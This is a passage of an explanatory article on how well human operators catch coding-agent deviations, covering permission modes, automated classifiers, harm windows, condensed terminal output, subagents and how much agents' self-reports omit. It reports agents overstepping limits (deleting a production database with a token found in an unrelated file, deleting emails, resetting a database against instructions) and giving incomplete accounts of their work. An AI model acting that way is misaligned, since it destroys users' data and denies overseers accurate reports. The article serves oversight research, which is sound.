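# How well human operators catch coding-agent deviations while watching live output

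## What an operator sees and can do while a coding agent works

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work on a computer. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands step by step until it finishes the task or stops without finishing. Widely used examples in 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot. All of them can run in a terminal, a text window that shows each step as a line or a short block. The *operator* is the person who supervises the agent while it works, usually the developer who set the task.

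Agents sometimes do things their operators never wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, gives examples from the company's internal incident log. One agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third attempted migrations (changes to how a database stores its data) on a live database. Whether an operator watching the screen could have prevented these actions depends a good deal on how the agent runs.

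### The agent's loop, and a short session

The software around the model runs a loop. It sends the model the operator's request and a list of available tools, and the model responds with a *tool call*, a single action on the environment such as reading a file, editing it or running a shell command. The software executes the call, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which then proposes the next call. The turn ends when the model replies with text and no tool call. A turn can last two minutes or several hours, and it runs without human input unless someone has set the software to stop and ask for it.

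Take an invented example. An operator is working on a billing program and types a request: one invoice test fails, find the bug and fix it, and don't touch the development database. That database is a single file in the project folder. It is outside version control, and the operator has spent an afternoon typing sample customers into it. Over the next two minutes these lines scroll past:

```
Read   tests/test_invoices.py               212 lines
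Bash   pytest tests/test_invoices.py        1 failed, 13 passed
Read   billing/totals.py                    148 lines
Edit   billing/totals.py                    +4 -2
Bash   pytest tests/test_invoices.py        1 failed, 13 passed
Bash   python scripts/reset_db.py --yes     done
Bash   pytest tests/test_invoices.py        14 passed
```

The problem is in the sixth line, where the agent ran a script that rebuilds the database from scratch, deleting the sample customers. The script took less than two seconds. The agent ran it because the test was failing on an outdated table of exchange rates in the database, and editing the code had not helped. The agent then reported that it had changed the rounding of invoice totals and that all 14 tests pass, which is accurate but omits the rebuild and the deleted customers.

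The reset is a *deviation*, an agent action that departs from what the operator asked for, allowed or intended. The closing message is the *self-report*, which the agent writes. The software around the agent keeps the *action log*, a record of executed tool calls. In the invoice session, the reset appears only in the log. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can export an event for every tool result and every approval decision, including whether a person or a configuration file made the decision, but this export is off by default. Claude Code saves a transcript of each session on disk. If an agent could edit its own log, the operator would have no log independent of the agent. Anthropic lists writing to these transcripts among the actions that Claude Code's automated check blocks by default.

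### Kinds of deviation

The cause of a deviation affects how easily an operator can spot it. In an honest mistake, the agent has the facts wrong. For instance, it may treat a shared resource as a test copy, or someone else's branch as its own. The command on the screen may make sense given those wrong facts, so the operator can't catch the mistake by reading the command carefully unless they also know the correct facts.

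An agent overreaches when it has the right goal but goes further towards it than the operator would approve, which Anthropic calls being "overeager". In one of the company's examples, an agent met an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens to use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes another case, in which someone asked for read-only access to billing data and the agent sought a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Anthropic considers overreach tricky to catch because it resembles reasonable problem-solving, and that seems right, since each step has a purpose that the operator shares.

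The database reset overlaps with overreach, but it also breached an explicit instruction. Such breaches should be the easiest deviations to recognise, because the operator can compare the action with their own words. Claude Code's automated check re-reads the conversation for limits such as "don't push", but Anthropic warns that a limit can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation to save space. A rule in a settings file is not lost this way.

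Finally, deliberate sabotage means that the agent pursues an aim of its own against the operator's. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, though it evaluates every model for it. Most of the evidence on what operators catch concerns the other three kinds, and it would be a mistake to apply those numbers to sabotage. An overeager agent doesn't try to hide the line of output that reveals what it is doing, whereas a saboteur could choose when to act and how to word its output. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) express the same reservation about OpenAI's automated reviewer in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, because a model that hides its intent may still write a request that looks benign.

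In prompt injection, an outsider redirects the agent by planting hostile instructions in a file or web page. The resulting deviation may look to the operator like any of the kinds above.

A deviation can also build up over many steps, none of which is alarming alone. This is called *drift*. If the agent in the billing program had fixed the rounding, then tidied the function that calls it, then updated the other callers to match, then added a library to make that easier, the operator might have ended up with changes to forty files after asking for one. No single line of that session would show the deviation the way the sixth line does in the original. Safeguards that review one tool call at a time are poorly suited to drift, because each call looks reasonable on its own.

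### Before, during and after

An operator has three chances to catch a deviation. The first is at approval, before the agent acts. The software can show a *permission prompt*, a dialogue where the operator allows or refuses one tool call. Some agents can also present a whole plan for approval before they edit anything. This is the only chance to catch a deviation before it has any effect.

During the run, the operator can watch the output and *interrupt*, or stop the agent before its turn ends. An interrupt prevents later steps and may cut short a slow command, but it doesn't undo a command that has finished. An operator who stopped the agent a few seconds after the reset would have prevented only the final test run, which was harmless.

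After the turn ends, the operator can review the work by reading the agent's self-report, the changed lines or the action log. Correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure at this stage is called *pushback*. Review is often enough for ordinary edits to code under version control, since the operator can restore the old version. It comes too late if the agent has deleted a file that has no backup or sent a secret off the machine.

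### Permission modes and their defaults

How much an operator relies on each of these chances depends largely on a setting called the permission mode. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, reduces permission systems to two questions: what the agent can touch and when it must ask. The permission mode determines when the agent must ask, while what it can touch is determined by a sandbox, a set of limits on file and network access that the operating system enforces.

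Traditionally, the agent asks the operator for approval before each action. In Claude Code's Manual mode, only reads run without a prompt, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The invoice session would have produced five prompts in that mode, four of them for harmless steps. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found this general type of approval in 15 of the 21 production agents they examined in April 2026. They also note that one request to refactor a module can trigger dozens of prompts.

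Operators respond by loosening the setting. One way is an allow-rule, which pre-approves every command that matches a pattern. Another is to *auto-approve*, so that tool calls run without asking the operator at all; Claude Code's name for the most extreme version is bypass mode. Anthropic reports that as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had created an allow-rule for shell commands. Five percent allowed any command whatever, and another 43% allowed a whole interpreter such as Python. The second rule is hardly narrower than the first, because a Python script can do nearly anything that a shell can. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Trębacz and colleagues saw the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users had pre-approved everything beginning with `python`. (One configuration file always allowed Codex to launch a second copy of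 itself with no restrictions.)

Many operators who were nominally approving commands had therefore already agreed to the risky ones in advance. In the newer arrangement, which Claude Code calls *auto mode*, a second model reviews tool calls in the operator's place. As Anthropic described the design in March, this second model, a classifier, reads the operator's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the output of its tools, so that the agent cannot persuade it to allow an action. When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the refusal and looks for another way, and the operator gets a notification. Claude Code goes back to prompting the operator only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

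Codex divides the work differently. By default it edits files and runs commands inside the project folder without asking, and it asks when it needs the network or a file elsewhere. Its automated option, Auto-review, hands those requests to a separate agent and leaves everything inside the sandbox alone. The database reset shows how much these differences matter:

| Arrangement | Example | What happens to the reset command |
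|---|---|---|
| Ask each time | Claude Code, Manual mode | It waits for the operator's answer |
| Allow-rule for `python` | Claude Code, Manual mode | It runs |
| Auto-approve | Claude Code, bypass mode; Codex, Full Access | It runs |
| Ask at the sandbox boundary | Codex, default | It runs, because the database is in the project folder |
| Automated check of commands | Claude Code, auto mode | The classifier decides, with "don't touch the database" in view |
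| Automated check at the boundary | Codex, Auto-review | It runs, and the reviewer never sees it |

Defaults matter because many people never change them, and they changed quickly in 2026. Claude Code used to start in Manual mode, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the automated check as an optional research preview. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had set something else. Version 2.1.283 extended this to interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan and provider, a change that *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described on 28 September. Sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations with the configuration for US health-privacy law, as do scripted runs with no mode set. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for Pro, Max and Team users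 in most of its other Claude apps the following week.

Codex has moved in the same direction, though according to its mid-2026 documentation, approval requests still go to the user by default. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026) describes a new flag in August, `--approve-for-me`, that sends these requests to Auto-review instead. Later that month, *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) recorded the end of two older settings, one that skipped prompts inside the sandbox and one, `untrusted`, that asked before anything except known-safe reads. GitHub Copilot gained a comparable mode on 26 October, in which a model approves clearly safe requests and passes all others to the operator (GitHub, 2026).

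Wang and colleagues argued that human approval is indispensable, citing as evidence that no production system relied on a model to judge the user's intent. That evidence soon became outdated, though their argument may still hold. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, but the typical Claude Code operator no longer sees a prompt before each command.

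In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 Codex actions stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would have interrupted the operator under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of those 720 and refused 7, and in the end 3 led to a question for a person. Neither manual approval nor auto-review covers the 9,280 sandboxed actions, so catching any deviation among them depends on watching and review. Similarly, in Claude Code's auto mode, most edits to files in the project folder skip the classifier.

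### What a timely catch requires

Live watching prevents harm only if five things happen in order: the interface displays the deviation, the operator is looking at it, the operator recognises it as a departure from the task, the operator acts, and the action takes effect before the damage is done. If each step has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the operator prevents the damage about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

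A permission prompt takes care of two of the five links by showing the command and holding it until the operator answers. The operator still has to look at the command, recognise the problem and be willing to refuse. This is evidently hard, since paid testers in an Anthropic experiment stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands at such a prompt. Without a prompt, all five links have to hold while the agent keeps working. In the invoice session, an operator who was reading every line and understood the sixth at once would still have had less than two seconds to stop the script.

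## How much time there is between a deviation and its harm

An operator who watches an agent live prevents the damage only if four delays, added together, are shorter than the time the deviation needs to do harm:

display delay + time until the operator looks + time to recognise the deviation + time to stop the agent < harm window

The *harm window* runs from the start of the deviation to the last moment when someone could still prevent the damage. The first three delays make up the *detection latency*, the time from the start of the deviation until the operator recognises it. An operator who watches the screen constantly eliminates the second delay but not the other three.

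Suppose the command appears on the screen at once, the operator needs four seconds to read it and see that it is wrong, and pressing the interrupt key takes one more second. These are guesses, and four seconds is optimistic for an unfamiliar command. With a total reaction time of five seconds, live watching can't prevent harm that happens sooner, such as the database reset in the invoice session.

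Most actions leave much more time than that. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified almost a million tool calls from the company's public API and judged only 0.8% of them irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who had opted into public logging, contains 2 million tool calls, or about 110 per session. At Anthropic's rate, the average session would include roughly one irreversible action. The API traffic covers many uses besides coding, and operators presumably wanted most of the irreversible actions, so this estimate gives an order of magnitude at best.

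### A deletion in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software manages reservations and customer records for car-rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, gave his account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to the task and deleted the volume with a single request. The volume held the production data and Railway's backups of it.

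| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday afternoon | The agent sends the request; the deletion takes nine seconds |
| Within 10 minutes | Crane alerts Railway's chief executive publicly on X |
| Saturday morning | Customers arrive to collect cars, and the rental businesses have no record of them |
| More than 30 hours after the deletion | Railway still can't say whether recovery is possible |
| Monday 27 April | Crane announces that Railway has recovered the data |

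The last entry comes from Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Crane does not mention whether anyone was watching the agent when it sent the request, and it isn't clear what the nine seconds measure (he calls it a "9-second API call"). If they are the harm window, an operator who takes five seconds to react had to be looking at the command within four. The window may have been even shorter. In Railway's response to the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that a deletion request sent this way ran immediately and could not be undone, so it was probably too late to intervene once the request reached Railway.

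The deviation arguably began earlier, though, because the agent was already overreaching when it searched unrelated files for a credential, before it had deleted anything. An operator who saw that search and treated it as a warning would have had some extra time, but Crane's account doesn't give the length of the search, so the amount is unknown.

The public alert came ten minutes after the deletion, which is fast by ordinary standards but was more than sixty times too slow to prevent the disruption. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reported an outage of more than 30 hours, and Crane spent the Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories and calendars. Railway did recover the data, so its permanent loss was still preventable for at least two days after the deletion. A single deviation can therefore have several harm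 windows, one for each kind of damage.

The time available to prevent the harm also depended on how the agent requested the deletion. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's web dashboard would have had 48 hours to change their mind. Railway has since extended that 48-hour period to requests from programs. The command on the operator's screen would look the same under either rule, so operators can't tell how much time they have unless they know how the system receiving the command behaves.

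PocketOS is an extreme case, but other operators have noticed damage promptly and been unable to reverse it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, and assessed the impact of the 207 that described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where their awareness was known. Some or all of the loss was permanent in 40% of the cases where the prospects of recovery were known. Both percentages are probably too high for file misuse in general, because people mostly report losses that they noticed and that upset them. Still, the reports show that an operator can notice harm immediately and be too late to prevent it. Operators can't rely on the agent to alert them either, because in 68% of the cases where its reaction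 was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

### Drift, and damage that comes after release

With drift, the operator has more time to respond but also takes longer to recognise the problem. Suppose that, in the version of the invoice session where the agent fixes the rounding and then keeps tidying, it leaves the task at minute 0 and at minute 20 merges its changes to forty files into a branch that other developers use. Until the merge, the operator can discard everything with one command. The harm window is twenty minutes, so the display delay and the interrupt key don't matter. The operator spends nearly all the time recognising that the work as a whole no longer matches the request.

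Drift also leaves the operator more to clean up the longer it continues, even before the window ends. An operator who recognises it at minute 12 is in time by the formula, but still has to sort through twelve minutes of the agent's work, some of which may be worth keeping.

Some departures from the task are easier to recognise. In one SWE-chat session, a user asked for an update to a README, the text file that introduces a project, and the agent started running installation commands in the shell. The user interrupted it and resent the request word for word. Recognising this deviation took no knowledge of the code, because the first command already didn't fit the request.

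A security flaw in finished code can go days or months without doing any damage. Baumann and colleagues scanned their developers' commits with Semgrep, a program that searches source code for known insecure patterns. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, commits introduced 0.47 findings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 where people had written all of it. A third of all the findings came from a single rule about how projects refer to outside build steps, so the count is a poor measure of severity. One finding was a Python function that built a shell command out of text an attacker might control. It did no harm when the agent wrote it or when the developer committed it, and would do none until someone attacked the released program.

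An operator watching live might have that line on screen for a few seconds of those days. If they miss it, plenty of time remains before the harm, but nothing on the screen prompts them to look again. Catching the flaw then depends on later review, testing and scanning.

An agent can send an access key to an attacker in a second, and interrupting the agent afterwards won't bring the key back. But the damage comes when the attacker uses the key, so the owner might have hours to cancel it if they know it was stolen. Zhong and colleagues examined cases where it was known whether the affected user found out. In 8% of them the user never did, and these typically involved silent theft of credentials.

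### How long a turn lasts

An operator can interrupt an agent only while its turn is running, and most turns are short. In the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat, the median turn lasts about 20 seconds, nine in ten turns end within a minute and a half, and one in a thousand lasts at least 55 minutes.

In Anthropic's figures, which cover all interactive use of Claude Code, the median was around 45 seconds and varied between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell to about 42 minutes by the time Anthropic published in February.

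Baumann and colleagues consider the two sets of figures broadly consistent, which is fair for the overall shape, but the medians differ by a factor of two. Differences in users, dates and model speed could explain the gap. SWE-chat covers early adopters of one logging tool, with about 16% of sessions coming from that tool's own code repository, and it runs from January to September 2026, mostly after Anthropic's period. Models also got faster, and Anthropic mentions a mode of Claude Opus 4.6 that generates output two and a half times as quickly. Whichever median is used, an operator has between 10 and 23 seconds left to interrupt if a deviation begins halfway through a median turn.

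About one turn in a thousand lasts 55 minutes or more. SWE-chat sessions contain about 13 prompts on average, so a developer would meet one roughly every 80 sessions, if Claude Code sessions resemble the rest of SWE-chat. Such a turn lasts at least as long as 165 median turns, and few people will watch the terminal throughout.

Whether live watching makes a difference depends on the operator's reaction time and the length of the turn. Watching can't prevent harm that occurs less than five seconds after the deviation. If the harm would occur only after the turn ends, the operator can usually wait for the agent to finish and review the result. Live watching is therefore useful for deviations that take between about 5 and 20 seconds to cause harm in a 20-second turn, or between five seconds and most of an hour in a 55-minute turn.

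### What an occasional glance can catch

During a long turn, operators do other things and check the terminal now and then. As a simple model, suppose an operator looks every *T* seconds and a deviation with harm window *w* starts at a random moment between two looks. The next look is equally likely to come at any point in the following *T* seconds, so the mean wait is *T*/2 and the chance that a look falls inside the harm window is min(1, *w*/*T*).

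If an operator looks every five minutes, *T* = 300 seconds. The chance that they look during a nine-second window like the one at PocketOS is 9/300, or 3%. On average, the next look comes two and a half minutes after the deviation, long after the database is gone. For drift with a 20-minute window, *w*/*T* = 1200/300 = 4, so the operator will look four times before the harm occurs.

The same formula works for an operator who looks only when the turn ends, with the length of the turn in place of *T*:

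| When the operator looks | Chance of a look within 9 seconds | Chance of a look within 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of a 20-second turn | 45% | 100% |
| At the end of a 45-second turn | 20% | 100% |
| Every 5 minutes | 3% | 100% |
| At the end of a 55-minute turn | 0.3% | 36% |

All these numbers overstate the operator's chances, because an operator who looks in the last second of the window has no time to react. Subtracting the five-second reaction time from *w* corrects for this. The chance for a nine-second window then falls from 3% to 1.3% with a look every five minutes, and from 45% to 20% with a look at the end of a 20-second turn. For an even chance against a nine-second window, the operator would have to look every eight seconds, which is almost continuous watching.

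The model assumes that looks are evenly spaced. If they instead come at random with the same average gap, the chance becomes 1 − e^(−*w*/*T*), which is still 3% for nine seconds and drops to 98% for twenty minutes. But the mean wait doubles to five minutes, because a deviation is more likely to start in a long gap than in a short one. The model also assumes that the timing of deviations is unrelated to the timing of looks. This assumption fails if operators look up whenever the agent does something risky, which would help them, or if they look away during the long routine stretches where drift tends to build.

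More important, the model assumes that an operator who looks will recognise the drift, and that the evidence will still be on the screen. If each look instead had a 30% chance of revealing the drift, four independent looks would catch it 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). Real looks are hardly independent, since an operator who took the extra edits for sensible housekeeping at minute 5 will probably think the same at minute 10. So 76% is also too high, and looking more often would help little.

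### Watching several agents

Many operators run more than one agent, and each extra terminal lengthens the gap between looks at the others. Researchers who study how one person supervises several robots estimate the limit with a formula called fan-out. *Neglect time* is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long the operator needs to set it right again. While the first robot works alone, the operator has time to attend to neglect time ÷ interaction time others, and adding the first robot back gives

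number of robots = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The obvious way to apply this to coding agents is to count an agent as needing attention when its turn ends. If turns last five minutes and the operator needs one minute to read the result and write the next prompt, the limit is 5/1 + 1 = 6 agents. If turns last 20 seconds and the operator still needs a minute, the limit is 1.3, which means one agent.

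But this calculation only gives the number of agents an operator can keep busy. To catch deviations in time, the operator has to return to each terminal early enough to react before the harm window closes. The acceptable neglect time is therefore the harm window minus the reaction time, and the interaction time is the time the operator spends checking each terminal. For drift with a 20-minute window and one-minute checks, the formula allows 20 agents. For a nine-second window and ten-second checks, it gives 1.4, so the operator can watch only one agent.

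The operator with six agents is well within the first limit but far outside the second. The operator leaves each terminal unwatched for five minutes at a time while attending to the others. The work would still feel safe, because the agents stay productive and the operator can still catch slow deviations.

Fan-out is optimistic in other ways too. It assumes that agents need attention one at a time, but two can go wrong in the same minute. It also leaves out the time the operator needs to recall each agent's task, which they must know to recognize a deviation. And the operator may not know how many agents there are. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat, the agent handed at least one task to a subagent, a second agent that it starts for part of the work.

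### What an interrupt stops

The last term in the timing condition, the time to stop the agent, looks like the easiest to keep small if a keypress stops the harmful action, since pressing a key takes under a second. An interrupt reliably ends the agent's loop, but its effect on steps already under way varies.

Interrupting a command doesn't undo what it has already done. If a script has deleted four of ten database tables when the operator interrupts it, those four stay deleted, and a program that depends on them may no longer run. Commands that the agent started in the background can keep running after the turn ends. In the agent OpenClaw, for instance, stopping the run and killing a background process are separate operations. According to OpenClaw's *FAQ*, the user kills a background process by asking the agent to issue a kill command for it.

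An interrupt also cannot stop a request that has reached another computer, such as one to send an email, make a payment or publish a package. Once Railway had accepted the deletion request from PocketOS, closing Cursor or even switching off the laptop would not have stopped the deletion.

After interrupting an agent, the operator may need to restore what it changed. Some agents save copies of files, called checkpoints, that the operator can restore. If the software makes these copies only when the agent uses its built-in editing tool, they won't include files that a shell command changed or deleted. Zhong and colleagues describe the same limitation in permission rules. The software around the agent implements the built-in file tools and can check each call, but a shell command runs another program whose effects on files it doesn't track. Shell commands make up more than 45% of the tool calls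 in SWE-chat, against 14% for edits with the built-in tools, though many shell commands only read. In the invoice session, going back to such a checkpoint would restore the code in `totals.py` but not the deleted sample customers.

Typing "stop" may not interrupt the agent either. Many agents accept new messages during a turn, but the software may hold them until a convenient point. Replit holds messages queued for its coding agent until the current turn ends, unless the user moves one into the active turn. It has a separate Stop button that interrupts the agent. OpenClaw now adds a message to the running turn by default, but only at the next call to the model, and OpenClaw's *Queue steering* warns that this does not interrupt a tool call already in progress.

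In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw to manage her email, giving it orders from her phone. OpenClaw is a general-purpose assistant, but like a coding agent, it runs tool calls in a loop on the user's own computer. Yue had told it to confirm before acting. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, that instruction disappeared when the software condensed the long conversation, and the agent began deleting her inbox.

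The operator saw the deletions happening but couldn't stop them remotely. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote on X, in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). She had to run to the Mac mini hosting the agent and kill every process on the machine. By then the deletions had affected hundreds of emails.

No account gives clock times, so nobody can say how long each stage took. The order of events is clear enough, though. The deletions were on her screen, she was looking, and she recognised them while they were still going on. The delay that cost her was the last one. Her screenshots show her sending "do not do that" and several sentences containing the word "stop", as PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* (2026) describes, but never "stop" by itself. Another user told her that the single word would have aborted the run. (PC Gamer also wonders whether the episode really happened, since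 "stop" seems such an obvious thing to try. It then concedes that people do odd things in a panic.)

The harm at PocketOS happened all at once, but Yue's emails were deleted one after another, each with its own harm window, so even a late stop could save the emails that remained. At a hypothetical rate of two emails a second, an agent would delete 120 emails during a minute's run to another room, and stopping it then would save the rest. Yue had been trying the same workflow for weeks on a small test inbox, where an equally slow stop would have done very little harm.

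OpenClaw almost immediately added "do not do that", "stop openclaw", "please stop" and equivalents in several other languages to the phrases that abort a run, according to the release notes for version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026). The phrase still has to be the entire message. Under the current list, "please stop deleting my emails" does not stop the agent, and the message waits for the next call to the model.

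## What the terminal shows and what it leaves out

Operators can't react to steps the terminal doesn't show. The software that runs coding agents omits or shortens much of what happens, mostly to keep the terminal readable. Some of what it displays is the agent's own description of its work.

### Three records of one session

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, distinguish three records of a session: the plan, the action log and the self-report. The plan is what the agent states it will do, either in prose ("I'll read the config, then update the handler") or as entries in a task list. The agent writes the plan and the self-report, but not the log.

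Within a few lines, a terminal may show an agent's plan to run the tests, a log entry for the test command and the agent's closing statement that the tests pass. Only the log entry is evidence that anything ran. Log entries give each command and its output, but not why the agent ran it or everything it changed.

### Condensed tool output

In the invoice session, every tool call had its own line with a file name or command. By late January 2026, Claude Code had stopped displaying reads and searches that way and was grouping them into rows such as "Read 3 files" or "Searched for 1 pattern". Developers objected in February, and Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team defended the change on Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny. He wrote that when Anthropic released Claude Code, the model could work alone for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. Now it often ran for minutes, hours or days,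 and the output could overwhelm a terminal. Anthropic's staff had tried the condensed view for over a month, and he reported that most users preferred it.

The developers who objected had been using the file names as an early warning. One had often seen Claude reading the wrong files and interrupted to add context. A chief technology officer wrote that in a large codebase, a file with "payment" in it may belong to an entirely different part of the business. This person would watch Claude read files for the first few seconds and then move on to another session. Someone else asked how knowing that Claude had read two files would help anyone. Cherny conceded that the design had "missed the mark for a subset of our users", and Anthropic changed the existing verbose mode so that users could see the file paths again.

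Cherny argued from users' preferences and the developers from their own experience, so neither side showed which display helps operators catch more deviations. A shorter display could help if it keeps the lines that matter. Grouping file reads hides no damage, since reading a file changes nothing, but it can hide a warning sign. At PocketOS, the name of the unrelated file that held the access token might have alerted an operator, but a count of files would not have.

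The release notes from Anthropic (2026) record a partial reversal on 17 February, when the row began to show the current file or search pattern while the group was active. The name disappears again when the row collapses, so an operator who looks after that sees only a number. *Show File in Collapsed Read*, a third-party patch, keeps the name visible. The detail is also still on disk, and in February Tessl, a company that distributes add-ons for coding agents, described a tool that reads Claude Code's local session logs and rebuilds the missing view in real time.

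Claude Code also shortens calls that do have effects. According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, calls to outside services through MCP, a standard for connecting agents to other software, collapse by default to a line like "Called slack 3 times". Three calls to Slack might be three searches or three messages to the whole company. An optional view, `/focus`, goes further and reduces tool calls to a one-line summary with the size of the edits. In that view the invoice session would look roughly like this, followed by the self-report:

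```
Read 2 files, edited 1 file (+4 -2), ran 4 commands
```

The database reset is one of the four commands. Operators can expand the detail by pressing Ctrl+O, which opens a full transcript, or by clicking on a result in Anthropic's newer full-screen display. Either takes about a second, but nothing in this line gives an operator a reason to do it.

Other tools condense output too. Qwen's *Compact Mode Design* compares the compact view of Qwen Code, another terminal agent, with Claude Code's. Both views show a hint to press Ctrl+O for the rest. A Cursor user reported in January 2026, in the forum thread *In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat*, that the file name appeared during a read and then vanished. That may have been a bug, since Cursor's support suspected the cause was a connected server that made many tool calls.

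Anthropic's *Agent view* describes a screen for operators running several sessions. Each background session has one row showing its latest status or question, so people can follow their agents "at a glance instead of scrolling through transcripts". Operators can easily see which agent is waiting for an answer, but an agent that is doing the wrong thing without stopping to ask appears under "Working".

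### Hidden reasoning

Before it acts, a model often works through the problem in text called reasoning. Claude Code stopped displaying this by default in 2026. In a later Hacker News thread, Cherny (again as bcherny) said that most people don't look at it and that leaving out the summaries makes responses faster. Users can turn the summaries back on with the `showThinkingSummaries` setting.

Some users had relied on the reasoning to catch mistakes before the agent acted on them. One would stop Claude whenever it was thinking in the wrong direction. Another ran programs that automatically interrupted the agent when the word "pragmatic" appeared in its reasoning, because in their experience the word meant a poor fix. If this works, it gives the operator extra time, because the warning comes before the tool call.

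Visible reasoning also produces false alarms. A third user had often seen Claude write confused reasoning and then do the right thing. Others in the thread cited Anthropic's research on an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which mentioned using a hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used one. An operator can reasonably treat odd reasoning as a cue to look closer, but clean reasoning is weak evidence that the next action will be fine.

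### Work inside subagents and scripts

Delegation to subagents, which Baumann and colleagues found in 48% of Claude Code sessions, removes stretches of work from the main display. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the delegation appears as a single row with a name and a short description, such as `code-improver(Suggest code improvements)`. The subagent's tool calls stay out of the main conversation, and only its final report comes back. The main agent then summarizes that report for the operator.

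By default, subagents can start further subagents, up to three layers down. Work at the lowest layer passes through three reports before the main agent describes it to the operator. Anthropic shortened these reports on 5 March 2026 to save tokens.

An operator can follow a subagent live by selecting its row in a panel below the prompt and opening its transcript. When the subagent finishes successfully, the row disappears at once, and a hint about where to find it stays for 30 seconds. On 6 November Anthropic added a list of subagents that finished earlier in the session, which makes them easier to review afterwards. Their transcripts stay on disk in separate files for 30 days by default. If a subagent needs permission for a tool call, the request appears in the main session. But in auto mode the classifier handles most of these calls, and until 3 November the main view showed nothing if the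 classifier's check gave no answer for a subagent's call.

Most kinds of subagent also start without the conversation. They work from a message that the main agent writes for them, plus any standing instruction files. If that message leaves out "don't touch the development database", the subagent can break a rule it never received, in a place where the operator isn't looking. (A *fork*, which copies the whole conversation, avoids this problem.)

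Even a fully visible command may not reveal what it does. The operator in the invoice session could read `python scripts/reset_db.py --yes`, but not the lines in the script that delete the data. The word "reset" happened to hint at the deletion, but if the file had been called `prepare_tests.py`, the command would have looked like routine setup, and a permission prompt showing only that command would have added no information. Claude Code also writes the output of background commands to a file, which the agent can read later, so the operator may not see that output live either.

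The action log also doesn't show what a script does when it runs. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich searched it for patterns that mark irreversible commands, such as forced pushes, hard resets and recursive deletes. They found 1,148 among 355,942 tool calls, or about one for every five sessions. A search like that would presumably miss the invoice reset, because the deletion is inside the script and the log records only that Python ran it.

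### How much a self-report covers

An operator who reads only the closing message, not the log, depends on what the agent reported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much agents report, using an earlier release of SWE-chat with 5,851 sessions from 205 repositories. About 83% of the sessions came from Claude Code. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each self-report into separate claims. Simple rules then matched claims to logged actions by file name or command, and the model judged the claims that the rules couldn't match.

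*Omission* is the share of logged actions that no claim refers to:

omission = 1 − (logged actions matched by a claim) ÷ (all logged actions)

In the invoice session, the agent made seven tool calls. Its report matches two of them, the edit to the rounding and the last test run, so omission is 1 − 2/7 = 0.71. Mean omission was 0.906 across the 5,115 sessions where the researchers could calculate it, so the average self-report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions.

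Much of this omission is due to the reports' brevity. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so a claim to have edited twelve files counts as one. At these medians, a report can't cover more than 4/59, or 7%, of the log, however honest the agent is. The study also compares only the last message of a session with all of its tool calls. Sessions typically have several turns, each with its own closing message, so an operator who read them all would probably learn of more than 9.4% of the actions.

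Omission also gives every action equal weight. In the invoice session, it would have fallen from 0.71 to 0.57 if the agent had mentioned either rebuilding the database or reading the test file.

*Recoverability* measures how well a reader could reconstruct the log from the report. The same model received only the report and listed the types of action it implied, such as reading, writing or running a command. The score is F1, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 if nothing matches:

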